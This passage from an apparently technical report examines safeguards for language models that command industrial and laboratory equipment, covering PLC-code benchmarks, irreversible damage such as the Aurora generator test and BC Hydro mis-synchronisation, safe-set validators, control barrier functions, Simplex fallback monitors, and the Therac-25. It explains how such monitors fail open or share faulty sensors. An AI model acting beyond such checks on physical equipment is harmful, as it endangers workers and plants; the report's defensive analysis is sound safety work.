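The 65 project tasks come from descriptions of ten industrial plants in an earlier benchmark from *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025). The gap between 89.4 and 52.2 is the most useful result because it shows how often a program compiles but behaves differently from the reference. Some of the differences may be harmless, since the scoring requires an exact match, but the score leaves out alarm and fault outputs, which are among the most important for safety. SemaPLC's advantage over Agents4PLC was much smaller with the best model, GPT-5.5 (65.4 against 63.6). The team did not repeat the runs to measure random variation, so that difference may be due to chance.

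The runtime tests clearly improved the output. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the models, the output score was 23.1 with no checks, 30.3 with the checklist, 43.7 after adding compilation and 54.1 after adding the tests. But the agent derives the tests from the same requirement as the program, so the same misreading of the requirement can affect both.

### What "verified" means in these figures

A program counts toward the 72.6% pass rate if the model checker proves at least 80% of its properties. The benchmark has about five properties per task, and a program with five can pass while violating one, which could be the rule about the pump. A plant would need to mark its safety properties as mandatory.

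The properties themselves were often wrong. When PLC engineers first audited the 117 tasks, which came from the Agents4PLC project, they found defects in 43. Some properties had incorrect constants or contradicted each other. Others were tautologies, which are true of any program, so engineers learn nothing about the code by proving them. The team eventually revised 53 tasks. A plant that writes its properties in a hurry is unlikely to do better than this published research benchmark.

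In a separate analysis of 1,293 programs written by SemaPLC, 32 used a standard delay timer. The model checker returned no conclusive result for any of their 174 properties, mostly because the translation failed or did not support the pattern. This is a limit of these particular tools, not of model checking in general, but it matters because plants routinely use delays, for example to enforce a minimum time between pump starts. The scoring fails closed by counting inconclusive results as failures. The practical alternative for timers is to test with forced inputs, which covers only the cases someone thought to try.

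### How much of the evidence comes from real plants

Very little of this evidence comes from physical equipment. Schall's scenarios are synthetic, and the plant in *OperAItor* and the six-module factory are simulations. Hofmann and colleagues used a real PLC, but they measured the values of four variables and describe no motor or heater connected to them. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025) used a mixing module, where the agents cleared a simulated or staged pipe clog after a few rejected attempts. Vyas and Mercangöz tried an earlier system on a small laboratory heater in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) and acknowledge that the equipment was slow and its conditions restricted. A slow heater gives the model time to reason and correct its errors, but a fast process may not.

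A controller is only part of a plant, and *PLCBench* (2026), which connected commercial PLCs to simulated processes, found that a controller's acceptance of a write is a poor measure of the write's physical effect. A validator's log of passed and blocked writes is a poor measure too, unless someone also records how the process responded.

SemaPLC is closest to industrial use. KUKA has built it into its engineering software, and according to reports from internal projects, it cuts PLC development time by an average of 45%. Those reports do not count faults found later on site. Engineers still commission each program with plant-specific tests, so any record of safe operation would partly reflect their work.

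*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (2026) describes a language model already in use at power plants. It answers engineers' questions about the control logic of gas turbines, using an exported copy, and sends no commands to the turbines. Other plants could collect evidence about a validator with similar caution by having a model propose setpoints that nobody applies, then comparing the validator's verdicts with what the operators did. The comparison would show how often the validator rejects a sensible change, but not what the approved changes would have done to the plant.

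## Permitted commands that cause permanent damage

When an approved setpoint turns out to be wrong, an operator can usually restore the previous one, but that may not undo any damage the equipment did in the meantime. Software errors are usually easier to reverse. A database logs each change, so it can roll back a transaction that fails halfway. If someone deletes the wrong table, an administrator can restore it from a backup. After a transaction is final, a program can often issue a compensating one, such as a refund for a mistaken charge.

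These repairs work because a copy of the data is as good as the original, but nobody can back up a turbine shaft or a flask of reacting liquid.

### Why the opposite command may not help

A command that reverses an actuator's movement may not reverse its effect. Closing a valve, for example, does not remove the acid it has already let into a tank. Cooling a protein solution from 90 °C back to 20 °C may not restore it either, because many proteins that unfold and clump together when hot stay clumped after they cool.

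Sometimes a remedy exists but the laboratory doesn't have it. For example, distillation can separate two mixed solvents, but a pipetting robot cannot distil. Timing matters too, because strong cooling may stop a reaction in its first minute but be useless by its fifth. Whether an effect is irreversible therefore depends not only on the command but also on the equipment available and how soon someone uses it.

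Replacing a broken part does not undo the damage. IEEE PSRC's *Practices for Generator Synchronizing Systems* (2024), a report by a working group of power engineers, describes a large steam-turbine generator whose rotor was damaged in December 2020 when the generator connected to the grid at the wrong moment. The outage lasted 98 days, and the total cost was about $16 million.

Equipment may be beyond repair even if its main fault is in its software. In 2026, the security company Forescout reported that its AI-assisted research had permanently disabled an industrial controller.

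### The generator at Idaho National Laboratory

In 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security deliberately wrecked a generator in the Aurora test at Idaho National Laboratory. The generator weighed 27 tons, according to Waltman's *Aurora*, which draws on documents the department released. EPRI's *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011) reports that the team operated the circuit breaker between the generator and the grid while the two were out of step, and the mechanical stress eventually damaged the generator. Perry Pederson, who directed the programme behind the test, recalled in Langner's *Aurora revisited by its original project lead* (2014) that some people were unsure of the outcome, but those who understood the physics expected to destroy the generator.

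Power stations routinely open and close the breakers that connect generators to the grid. A command to close one is well formed and contains no number for a range check to test. Whether closing it causes damage depends on the state of the generator and the grid at that moment.

The grid's voltage rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second. A generator that is spinning but not yet connected produces its own alternating voltage, which may peak earlier or later than the grid's. Engineers measure this offset as a phase difference, δ, where 360° is one full cycle. If both voltages have the same frequency and the same peak value V, the voltage across the open breaker is the difference between them:

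V sin(ωt + δ) − V sin(ωt) = 2V sin(δ/2) cos(ωt + δ/2)

Here t is time and ω is the frequency in radians per second. The cosine varies between −1 and 1, so the difference peaks at 2V sin(δ/2).

| Phase difference δ | Peak voltage across the open breaker |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0 |
| 10° | 17% of V |
| 60° | 100% of V |
| 180° | 200% of V |

When the breaker closes, this voltage drives a current through the generator. *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro* (Nagpal, Gu and colleagues, 2022) estimates the current as (2V/X) sin(δ/2), where X is the combined opposition of the generator, transformer and grid to alternating current. The current produces a torque that pulls the rotor into step with the grid. The rotor needs only a slight correction if δ is small, but if δ is large, the torque acts to turn a very heavy rotor through a large angle almost at once, which twists the shaft.

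Manufacturers design generators to survive a short circuit at their terminals, but IEEE PSRC warns that closing the breaker at the wrong moment can produce even greater forces. These may break something immediately or use up part of the shaft's fatigue life, the number of stress cycles the metal can take before it cracks. Reopening the breaker stops the current but doesn't restore the lost fatigue life.

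EPRI points out that a switching mistake can do the same damage as an attack. A language model with permission to close the breaker could therefore cause that damage by closing it at the wrong moment, even if the model was neither malicious nor misled by planted text.

### How a synchronism check decides

A synchronism-check relay compares the size, frequency and phase of the generator's voltage with the grid's, and lets the breaker close only if all the differences are small enough. The standards cited by IEEE PSRC require generators to withstand closing when the phases differ by up to 10°, the frequencies differ by up to 0.067 Hz, and the generator's voltage is up to 5% above the grid's.

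At a frequency difference of 0.067 Hz, the permission lasts less than a second, because the phase difference changes by about 24° per second and the window runs only from −10° to +10°. A language model that reasoned for a few seconds after reading the phase would be acting on an old value. The accelerator's magnets had the same time-of-check problem, but with a much longer deadline.

Power stations time the closing of a generator's breaker with an autosynchroniser, which adjusts the generator's speed and voltage and closes the breaker as the phase difference approaches zero. If a model has to start generators at all, its command should be `synchronise_generator` rather than `close_breaker`, because `synchronise_generator` leaves the timing to this device. The Advanced Photon Source's `acquire_image` command is safer than separate shutter commands for the same reason.

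Accounts conflict on whether a synchronism check would have saved the generator in the Idaho test. Control Global's *Misconceptions about Aurora* maintains that all the usual protection was active during the test, including synchronism-check relays. IEEE PSRC defines an Aurora attack as one in which the attacker can bypass or disable the normal synchronisation logic. The test therefore proves that closing a breaker at the wrong moment can destroy a generator, but it is poor evidence of whether a synchronism-check relay would prevent the damage.

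### A perfect reading at the worst angle

The Canadian utility BC Hydro had a clearer failure of the check, with no attacker involved. On December 3, 2021, a crew was testing a large hydroelectric generator after a modernisation. An automatic synchroniser, supervised by a synchronism-check relay, connected the generator to the grid. Another generator at the plant tripped, and the crew found a fault in its speed controller that seemed to explain the trip. They also suspected that the generator under test had connected at a large phase difference, which they attributed to drift in the breaker's closing time.

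On December 7 they took more care, watching a synchroscope, a dial that shows the phase difference, and closing the breaker by hand exactly when the dial read zero, but the true phase difference was 180°, as it had been the first time.

Nagpal and colleagues traced both events to one small transformer that supplied the reference voltage. An installer had followed a drawing that showed the terminals in a different order from the actual part, so the connection inverted the signal. The autosynchroniser, the synchroscope and the relay all took their reference from this transformer, so all three were wrong in the same way. A commissioning test should have caught the mistake, but nobody had recorded the measurement that would have revealed it. Whoever prepared the official report started from the report for the previous generator and left its perfect values in.

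The second closing produced a peak current of 232,000 amperes and a torque of about four times the generator's rated value. Several protective functions began to respond, but none tripped, because engineers had designed them for other faults. The crew carried on with a 30-hour test and became suspicious only afterwards. Later tests found no damage, though Nagpal and colleagues could not say how much of the equipment's life the two events had used.

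A validator that read the phase difference from the same transformer would have approved both closings and logged both as normal. A second validator would have helped only if it had its own measurement. An alarm on the generator's current could have detected the first bad closing, because that measurement did not depend on the miswired transformer. The alarm would have come too late to prevent the first closing, but it would probably have prevented the second.

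Damage accumulates. IEEE PSRC describes a transformer that developed a fault after one closing 180° out of phase and was destroyed by the next.

### A reactor that is too cold

A bad command stresses a generator's shaft within a fraction of a second, but in a chemical reactor the danger can build up for an hour while every reading looks normal.

Suppose a vessel holds one reactant and a pump slowly adds a second. The reaction gives off heat, and water in a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. The pump may add up to 1% of the second reactant's total amount per minute. This limit should keep the heat manageable, because the second reactant is expected to react soon after it enters. If the vessel is too cold, however, the second reactant builds up in the liquid and can then react all at once when the vessel warms up.

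Chemical engineers estimate the worst outcome with a simple sum:

peak temperature = process temperature + unreacted fraction × adiabatic rise

The adiabatic rise is how much hotter the mixture would get if the full charge reacted and no heat escaped. The unreacted fraction is the share of the full charge that is in the vessel but has not reacted. The sum gives the peak temperature the planned reaction would reach if cooling failed completely.

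In this example, the reaction has an adiabatic temperature rise of 150 K, and the pump has fed each of two batches for 70 minutes at the permitted 1% per minute. The first batch stayed at 60 °C, and most of the reactant reacted as it arrived. The second was at 20 °C, where almost nothing reacted, and the jacket then quickly warmed it to 60 °C.

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Reactant added | 70% | 70% |
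| Reactant still unreacted | 20% | 70% |
| Thermometer reading | 60 °C | 60 °C |
| Peak temperature if cooling fails | 90 °C | 165 °C |

Suppose the mixture starts to decompose at 140 °C. The first batch would stay 50 degrees below that temperature. The second would pass it, and the decomposition would release more heat, raising the temperature beyond 165 °C. Decomposition often also produces gas, which raises the pressure. Yet the two batches have the same feed record and thermometer reading.

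Stopping the pump does not remove what it has already added to the vessel. Operators may be able to increase the cooling or flood the vessel with cold solvent, but only if the equipment is already installed and they start it early enough.

A validator can estimate the unreacted fraction from a heat balance. It adds the heat removed by the cooling water to any heat that has warmed the mixture, then compares the total with the heat the added reactant should have released. The estimate needs a safety margin, partly because the mixture also decomposes below 140 °C, though more slowly. If it stays warm for hours, it may reach a runaway from a temperature that looked safe in a short test.

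### The explosion at Institute, West Virginia

On August 28, 2008, a vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, during a restart. In its preliminary findings, the US Chemical Safety Board attributed the explosion to a runaway reaction (CSB, 2009). The heat and pressure burst the vessel, which flew about 50 feet and demolished process equipment. Two workers died and eight others were injured.

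ISHN's *CSB* (2011), a trade magazine's summary of the final report, lists mistakes, a premature startup and the override of a safety feature among the causes. The vessel was meant to break down leftover pesticide in hot solvent, a little at a time. The overridden interlock should have kept pesticide out until the vessel contained clean solvent at the minimum safe temperature. With the interlock overridden, pesticide accumulated and then decomposed faster than the cooling could remove the heat.

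Unlike in the invented reactor, the decomposition here was the intended reaction. The cause was still accumulation in a vessel that was not ready, and the missing condition was about the vessel's state, not the size of the feed. People, not a language model, overrode the interlock. According to CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2017), the board later recommended that the company's hazard studies examine the intentional bypassing of safeguards. An agent that starts up equipment should have no command that disables a safeguard, however often the safeguard delays it.

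### Which states a command may lead to

A better rule than banning every irreversible command is to accept a command only if it leaves the equipment in a state from which a person or program can still keep it safe. A ban would shut down most laboratories, because making a compound normally uses up the starting materials permanently.

Control engineers can state this rule exactly. Let *x* be the physical state, *u* a command, and *w* a disturbance such as a cooling failure. A model of the equipment predicts the next state, f(x, u, w).

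- **A** is the set of admissible states, which satisfy every safety limit now.
- **W** is the set of disturbances that the engineers have decided to consider.
- **S** is a part of A with a special property: from every state in S, at least one available command leads back into S whatever disturbance in W occurs.

A command *u* is acceptable in state *x* if f(x, u, w) is in S for every *w* in W. If the equipment starts in S and a validator accepts only such commands, the equipment can always stay in S, because there is always another acceptable command, even if it is only "stop feeding".

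A fixed limit such as "*u* is between 0 and 1% per minute" doesn't depend on the state *x*, so it must give the same result for both batches. A limit on the current temperature does depend on *x*, but it checks only whether *x* is in A. At 60 °C the second batch is in A, because 60 is below 140, but it is outside S, because nobody could rely on keeping it below 140 °C if the cooling failed.

In this example, S is the set of states where M ≤ 140. M is the peak temperature from the sum above, T + 150X, where T is the process temperature in °C and X is the unreacted fraction. If the pump and heater are off and no heat escapes, the reaction raises T by exactly as much as it lowers 150X, so M stays the same. If the cooling works, M falls. A mixture with M at or below 140 therefore stays there once the pump and heater stop.

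Suppose a model issues a command to add another 10% of the charge. From the first batch's state, M would rise from 90 to 105, and the validator would accept the command. If the vessel were at 60 °C with 50% unreacted, M would rise from 135 to 150, and the validator would reject it.

When the second batch was still at 20 °C with 70% unreacted, M was 20 + 105 = 125, so the vessel was still in S. The command to warm it to 60 °C, the recipe's normal temperature, took it out of S. A validator that checked only the pump would have missed this. Warming the vessel to 30 °C would have raised M only to 135, and the operator could then have waited for some of the reactant to react and the jacket to remove the heat.

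The set protects only against the disturbances listed in W. M stays constant if the cooling fails, but not if the heater sticks on, so operators who want protection against a stuck heater have to include it in W and use a smaller S. If an impurity lowers the decomposition temperature to 110 °C and nobody has considered that, the validator will keep accepting states that are no longer safe.

The rule also protects only what the limits describe. An agent can use up an irreplaceable sample while staying within S, so a laboratory still needs a separate cap on total sample use.

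### Control barrier functions

Control engineers have two well-developed ways to enforce such a set while equipment is running. Together they are the best answer to the objection that outside code can't judge a command by its consequences. One, the control barrier function, turns the set into a limit that tightens as the equipment gets closer to danger.

The engineer chooses a function h(x) that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For the reactor, h = 140 − M, the number of degrees left before the worst case reaches decomposition. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard condition for equipment that changes as dx/dt = f(x) + B(x)u, where f now describes how the equipment changes by itself and B how the command affects it:

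∇h(x) · (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The condition lets h shrink, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero. As a result, h stays on or above the decaying curve h(0)e^(−αt), which never goes below zero if the system starts in the safe set. The system therefore remains in that set, a property called forward invariance.

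For the reactor with no cooling and the heater off, h falls by 150 times the feed rate *u*. The condition becomes 150u ≤ αh, or u ≤ αh/150. With α set to 0.06 per minute, the limits are as follows:

| State at 60 °C | h | Highest safe feed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% unreacted | 50 | 2% per minute |
| 50% unreacted | 5 | 0.2% per minute |
| 53.3% unreacted | 0 | No feed |

A safety filter then picks the permitted command closest to the one the main controller requested. A request for 1% per minute passes unchanged in the first row, becomes 0.2% in the second and zero in the third. The pump's own limit of 1% per minute still applies.

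Correcting a request this way is a form of clamping, which is a poor way to handle a typing error. But a filter that recalculates a feed rate every second can't pause to confirm each request, and a small correction is often better than none. It would be sensible to reject nonsensical requests before they reach the filter, let the filter correct the rest, and report every correction to the model and the operator. Frequent corrections suggest that the model's estimate of the system's state is wrong.

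The filter cannot always find a safe command. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, explain that the filter's calculation may have no solution when safety constraints conflict with the limits of the actuators. A robot arm moving toward a wall at 1 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² needs 0.25 m to stop. If the filter first intervenes 0.1 m from the wall, no permitted command will prevent the collision. For linear systems, the paper gives tests that engineers can run in advance to find where the calculation will always have a solution.

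A badly chosen barrier function can fail even with unlimited braking. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) discusses barrier functions whose rate of change does not depend directly on the command. If h is only the distance to the wall, its rate of change is the arm's speed, but the command sets the acceleration, so the condition does not restrict the command. Engineers fix this by including speed in the barrier function, for example by subtracting the stopping distance from the distance to the wall.

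Disturbances also weaken the guarantee. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that a disturbed system may leave the original set, though it stays within a somewhat larger one. The larger set must also be safe, so the engineer should place the barrier some distance inside the real limit. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) describes an industrial filter that is guaranteed to keep a system within its constraints as long as disturbances stay within an assumed bound. The paper also describes a faster version that uses a learned approximation, but the formal guarantee covers only the exact calculation, so a plant that installs the faster version should not cite the proof for it.

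### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture has a capable but unverified advanced controller, a simple baseline controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. The advanced controller's commands go through unchanged until the baseline controller has to take over. A language model could be the advanced controller. For the reactor, the baseline controller might only stop the pump, turn off the heater and open the cooling valve.

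*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the baseline controller can keep the system safe from then on. The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller before the system leaves the recoverable set, and it needs a margin because it checks only at intervals. A common margin is the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the time between checks.

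In the reactor, feeding at 1% per minute raises M by at most 1.5 degrees per minute. If the module checks M every minute, it should switch when M reaches 138.5 degrees. If it checks every ten minutes, it has to switch at 125, which rules out many batches that would have been fine. Measurement errors require a further margin. Slow or poor measurements therefore reduce production even when the module allows for them correctly, and can lead to the loss of the vessel when it doesn't.

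The fallback determines how much freedom the advanced controller gets. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) describes a system for mobile robots that switches among several verified controllers and works out the safe region for the current context. The system stayed safe under injected faults and protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. Similarly, in a reactor, a tank of cold solvent that could reliably flood the vessel would make some states above M = 140 recoverable, so the module could let the advanced controller run longer before switching.

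Some good fallback controllers are too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks during operation. Before the system accepts a new command, it checks whether a safe sequence of fallback commands would still be available afterwards. If not, it follows the last sequence that passed. In one case study, neural networks flew groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

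That result is encouraging for language models, because the method needs no information about how the main controller works. But it relies on well-known equations of aircraft motion and on the position and speed of every aircraft, and a laboratory often lacks comparable equations and measurements. Nobody can write h(x) for an unlabelled bottle, and a new reaction may have an adiabatic temperature rise that nobody has measured. Suppose the filter assumes a rise of 150 K but the true rise is 180 K. For a vessel at 60 °C with half its charge unreacted, the filter would calculate a peak of 135 °C and let the pump continue, but the vessel would reach 150 °C. If the language model estimated the missing number, the guarantee would depend on the same model whose commands the filter is supposed to check.

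These methods therefore work much better for temperatures, positions, speeds and electrical phase than for unfamiliar chemistry. For an uncharacterised reaction, a laboratory can use amounts so small that the fume cupboard would contain even a complete runaway.

The fallback also has to work when it is needed. A fallback that opens a cooling valve fails if the valve has seized or the water is off. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the Simplex guarantee assumes the system starts in a recoverable state, and that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the decision module runs on the same computer as the language model's software and that computer freezes, the pump may keep running at its last setting because the module can't stop it.

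## Protection that works whatever command is sent

A reactor's fallback controller can't stop the pump if the computer it runs on freezes. A pressure switch wired into the pump's power supply still can, because it doesn't depend on the computer or on a correct command. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, is the best-known case of a manufacturer replacing hardware protection with software. It had no language model, so it is evidence about relying on software checks in general.

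### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a weak electron beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays, which a filter evened out. A turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam reached the patient with the turntable in the wrong position, it would cause a massive overdose.

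The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the spreading of the beam, and mechanical interlocks that kept the machine from operating unsafely. According to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, did not duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six people massive overdoses of radiation.

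Two of the accidents happened in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986, and both patients died. The operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. One part of the program registered the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position, but another part had already read the first entry and kept the beam at X-ray strength. The screen showed the corrected prescription. The first patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads (an older unit of radiation dose) instead of the intended 180.

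A different fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The software checked the turntable's position before firing only if a certain variable was not zero. The program requested the check by adding 1 to the variable on each pass through a loop, but the variable was a single byte, which returns to zero after 255. On every 256th pass, the program therefore skipped the check, which means the check failed open, in the terms used for validators. The operator pressed the "set" button during one of these passes, and the beam fired with neither the target nor the magnets in its path.

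AECL had already tried to fix the machine once, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. It suspected a faulty switch, modified the machines and claimed they were now at least 100,000 times safer. That December, a modified machine in Yakima overdosed a woman.

After the Tyler accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago found that the older Therac-20's software had the same editing fault as the Therac-25's. On the Therac-20, the fault had blown fuses but injured nobody, because the hardware kept the beam from turning on. The hardware had also hidden the fault, and AECL reused software from the Therac-20 in the Therac-25.

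Leveson and Turner concluded that fixing individual bugs does not make a system safe, and that AECL's basic mistakes were poor software engineering and a design that depended on software for safe operation. They also noted that the Therac-25 was unusual in having coding errors, and that most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, such as omissions and mishandled system states. A validator that approves 120 °C without knowing that the beaker holds carbon disulfide has faulty requirements, which better programming would not fix.

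Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete. But the two faults and the blown fuses are well enough documented to support the main conclusion.

### What each kind of device can prevent

A safety instrumented system (SIS) has a sensor, a controller and a valve or switch that are separate from the equipment that runs the process. On the reactor whose contents decompose at 140 °C, an SIS might shut the feed valve and open the cooling valve at 100 °C. It would do so whether a language model, an operator or a broken PLC had caused the heating. But it responds only to what its sensor measures. The batch with 70% of its reactant unreacted was at a normal 60 °C, so this SIS would not act until the runaway had begun, which might be too late.

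An SIS usually contains software too. In *The Therac-25*, a 2017 look back at the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to tamper with the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a physical key switch to block reprogramming, but someone had left the switch in the position that allows it. A laboratory that gives a model access to its control network should keep the safety controllers off that network, or at least keep the switch locked and store the key elsewhere.

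A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure in the vessel exceeds a set value, so the valve needs no electricity. Engineers size it for the worst case they have considered. A reaction that makes gas faster than in that case can still burst the vessel, and a sticky product can block the valve. When the valve works, it protects the vessel but doesn't save the batch, and the released contents have to go somewhere safe.

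Fuses and current-limited power supplies protect wiring, motors and magnets from overheating, but a limit that protects a cable may be far too high for the device connected to it. A supply limited to 1 A will deliver 0.9 A to a device that burns out at 0.9 mA.

An emergency stop depends on a person noticing the problem and reaching the button. That works for a robot arm moving slowly towards a rack of glassware, but it would not have protected the generator in the Aurora test, where each closing of the breaker stressed the shaft in a fraction of a second. The button also has to interrupt the machine's power or its safety circuit directly, because a "stop" tool that the model calls is just another command.

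Force-limited robots detect contact through motor currents or force sensors and stop before they push too hard. Limits on speed and moving mass reduce the force of a collision. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 gave a maximum force of 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, for a hand trapped against a surface. These limits don't prevent every injury, because a scalpel pushed with the same force would cut to the bone, and a robot can spill acid on someone without touching them.

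None of these devices would stop a pipetting robot from adding the wrong reagent to the last sample, because the force, current and pressure would all be normal. They also protect only against hazards that someone anticipated. For a hazard that nobody has analysed, the surest protection is not to let the agent control the equipment, as the Duke laboratory did with its oven.

### When stopping is unsafe

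Most of these devices protect by stopping something, but some processes aren't safe when stopped. If a power cut stops the stirrer in a reactor, the liquid near the wall still loses heat to the jacket but the liquid in the middle hardly cools. Reactants can also settle into layers and react violently when the stirrer restarts. If an emergency stop locks a robot's joints while the arm is pressing someone against a bench, the person stays trapped. A gripper that needs power to stay closed drops whatever it is holding when the power is cut.

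Machine builders can choose a category 0 stop, which removes power at once, or a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to a controlled halt before removing power. A category 1 stop suits an arm carrying an open flask. Designers of process plants make a similar choice when they select the fail state of each valve.

Safe positions have to be chosen for the whole process, because the safe position of one part may depend on another. Closing a reactor's outlet is a sensible response to a downstream leak only if the feed stops too. If an agent's commands can put the equipment into a state from which no available stop is safe, an interlock added afterwards won't help. This is why equipment should stay inside the safe set S and interlocks should be designed before the agent is connected.

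### How engineers measure reliability

A protective device spends most of its life doing nothing, so engineers ask how likely it is to fail when something finally calls on it. They call this the probability of failure on demand (PFD). The international standard IEC 61508 divides it into four safety integrity levels (SILs), here for devices that act no more than about once a year:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures |
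|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Fewer than 1 in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Fewer than 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

For a single device, the average PFD is roughly λT/2, where λ is the rate of hidden failures and T is the time between tests. The formula divides by two because a failure occurs, on average, halfway between tests. Suppose a shut-off valve seizes about once in 50 years, so λ is 0.02 per year. With a yearly test, its PFD is 0.01. Testing the same valve every three months lowers the PFD to 0.0025, which is in the SIL 2 range, because people find out sooner if the valve is stuck.

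This formula doesn't work for a validator, because software doesn't seize. A given version either handles an input correctly or doesn't, and testing the same input every three months reveals nothing new. IEC 61508 deals with software mainly by prescribing how to develop and verify it, with stricter methods at higher levels. IEC 61511, the version for process plants, lets engineers credit an ordinary control system with reducing a risk by at most a factor of ten. A validator written as ordinary software should probably get no more credit.

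### How a shared cause spoils the product

Suppose bad commands get past the validator once a year, and two protective layers stand behind it, each with a PFD of 0.01. If the layers fail independently, both fail together on

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of demands, which would mean one accident in 10,000 years.

Now suppose that 5% of each layer's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a blocked pipe that feeds both pressure sensors. The chance that both fail is then the shared part plus the product of the independent parts:

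0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0005 + 0.00009 = 0.00059

That is one accident in about 1,700 years, nearly six times the rate in the first calculation. The shared cause accounts for most of the higher rate. A third layer on the same pipe would lower the figure only to about 0.0005, whereas three independent layers would give 0.000001.

BC Hydro's generator had three devices that all took their reference from one miswired transformer, so they gave no more protection against that fault than one device would. Similarly, if a validator reads the same thermometer as the interlock, a bad reading can make both fail. The 5% in this example is an assumption, and the share in a real plant is hard to measure because joint failures are rare. Giving each layer its own sensor and power supply, and preferably a different maker, improves protection more than adding another layer of the same kind.

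### Why 3,000 trials

A laboratory might hope to show by testing that its validator fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous commands, the threshold for SIL 3. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is 0.999ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is lower, the laboratory needs enough trials that a clean record would be at most 5% likely at that rate:

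0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the laboratory needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 4,700 in total with no further failure. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs 30,000 trials without a failure. At ten physical trials a day, even 3,000 trials would take ten months.

Getting a representative sample is harder than running enough trials. The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of the dangerous commands the validator will face, and nobody has such a sample for a new agent. An attacker picks the inputs most likely to make the validator fail. Any change to the validator's code means repeating the trials, since the new version has no record. The 1,932 scripts in the Duke group's test would have been too few even if they had all been dangerous, randomly sampled and correctly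 blocked.

The Yakima fault shows that equipment can pass many tests and still be unsafe. If each press of the "set" button had a 1 in 256 chance of coinciding with a counter value of zero, a tester who pressed it 100 times would have had a 68% chance of missing the fault. Finding it with 95% probability would have taken about 770 presses, all with the turntable in the wrong position. A mechanical interlock on the turntable needs far fewer tests, because it has no hidden counter and an engineer can see how it works.

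### What governments advise

Nine agencies from seven countries set out their position in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published on December 3, 2025. Operational technology (OT) is equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. The agencies write that AI may be unreliable and can make things up, so AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments".

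This advice is strong, but it is voluntary and applies only to decisions about physical safety. A model that proposes a more efficient setpoint is not obviously making a safety decision, although it makes one in effect if nothing else keeps the setpoint safe. The agencies' advice on control more generally, also voluntary, is to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop and to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They warn that when an AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it, which is a good reason not to treat the person as the only safeguard.

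The agencies have not replaced that document. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written in May by six agencies from five countries, covers AI agents in general and refers readers to the 2025 principles for governance in OT. It is more restrictive in one respect, recommending agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also recommends that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval. Osprey's "selective" setting contradicts this advice by leaving that decision to the model. In October the US National Security Agency issued guidance on securing OT networks, and ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* still refers readers to the December 2025 document for the use of AI.

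Some plants have moved faster than the advice in connecting AI to their control systems. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 26% of AI systems operating in industrial plants could write data or commands back to the control system, and another 26% of respondents did not know whether theirs could (Help Net Security, *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one*, 2026). The survey covers AI of all kinds, so it doesn't show how many of these systems use language models. The respondents who didn't know are more worrying, because they can't have designed protection around a connection they are unaware of.

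### Robot standards and the Machinery Regulation

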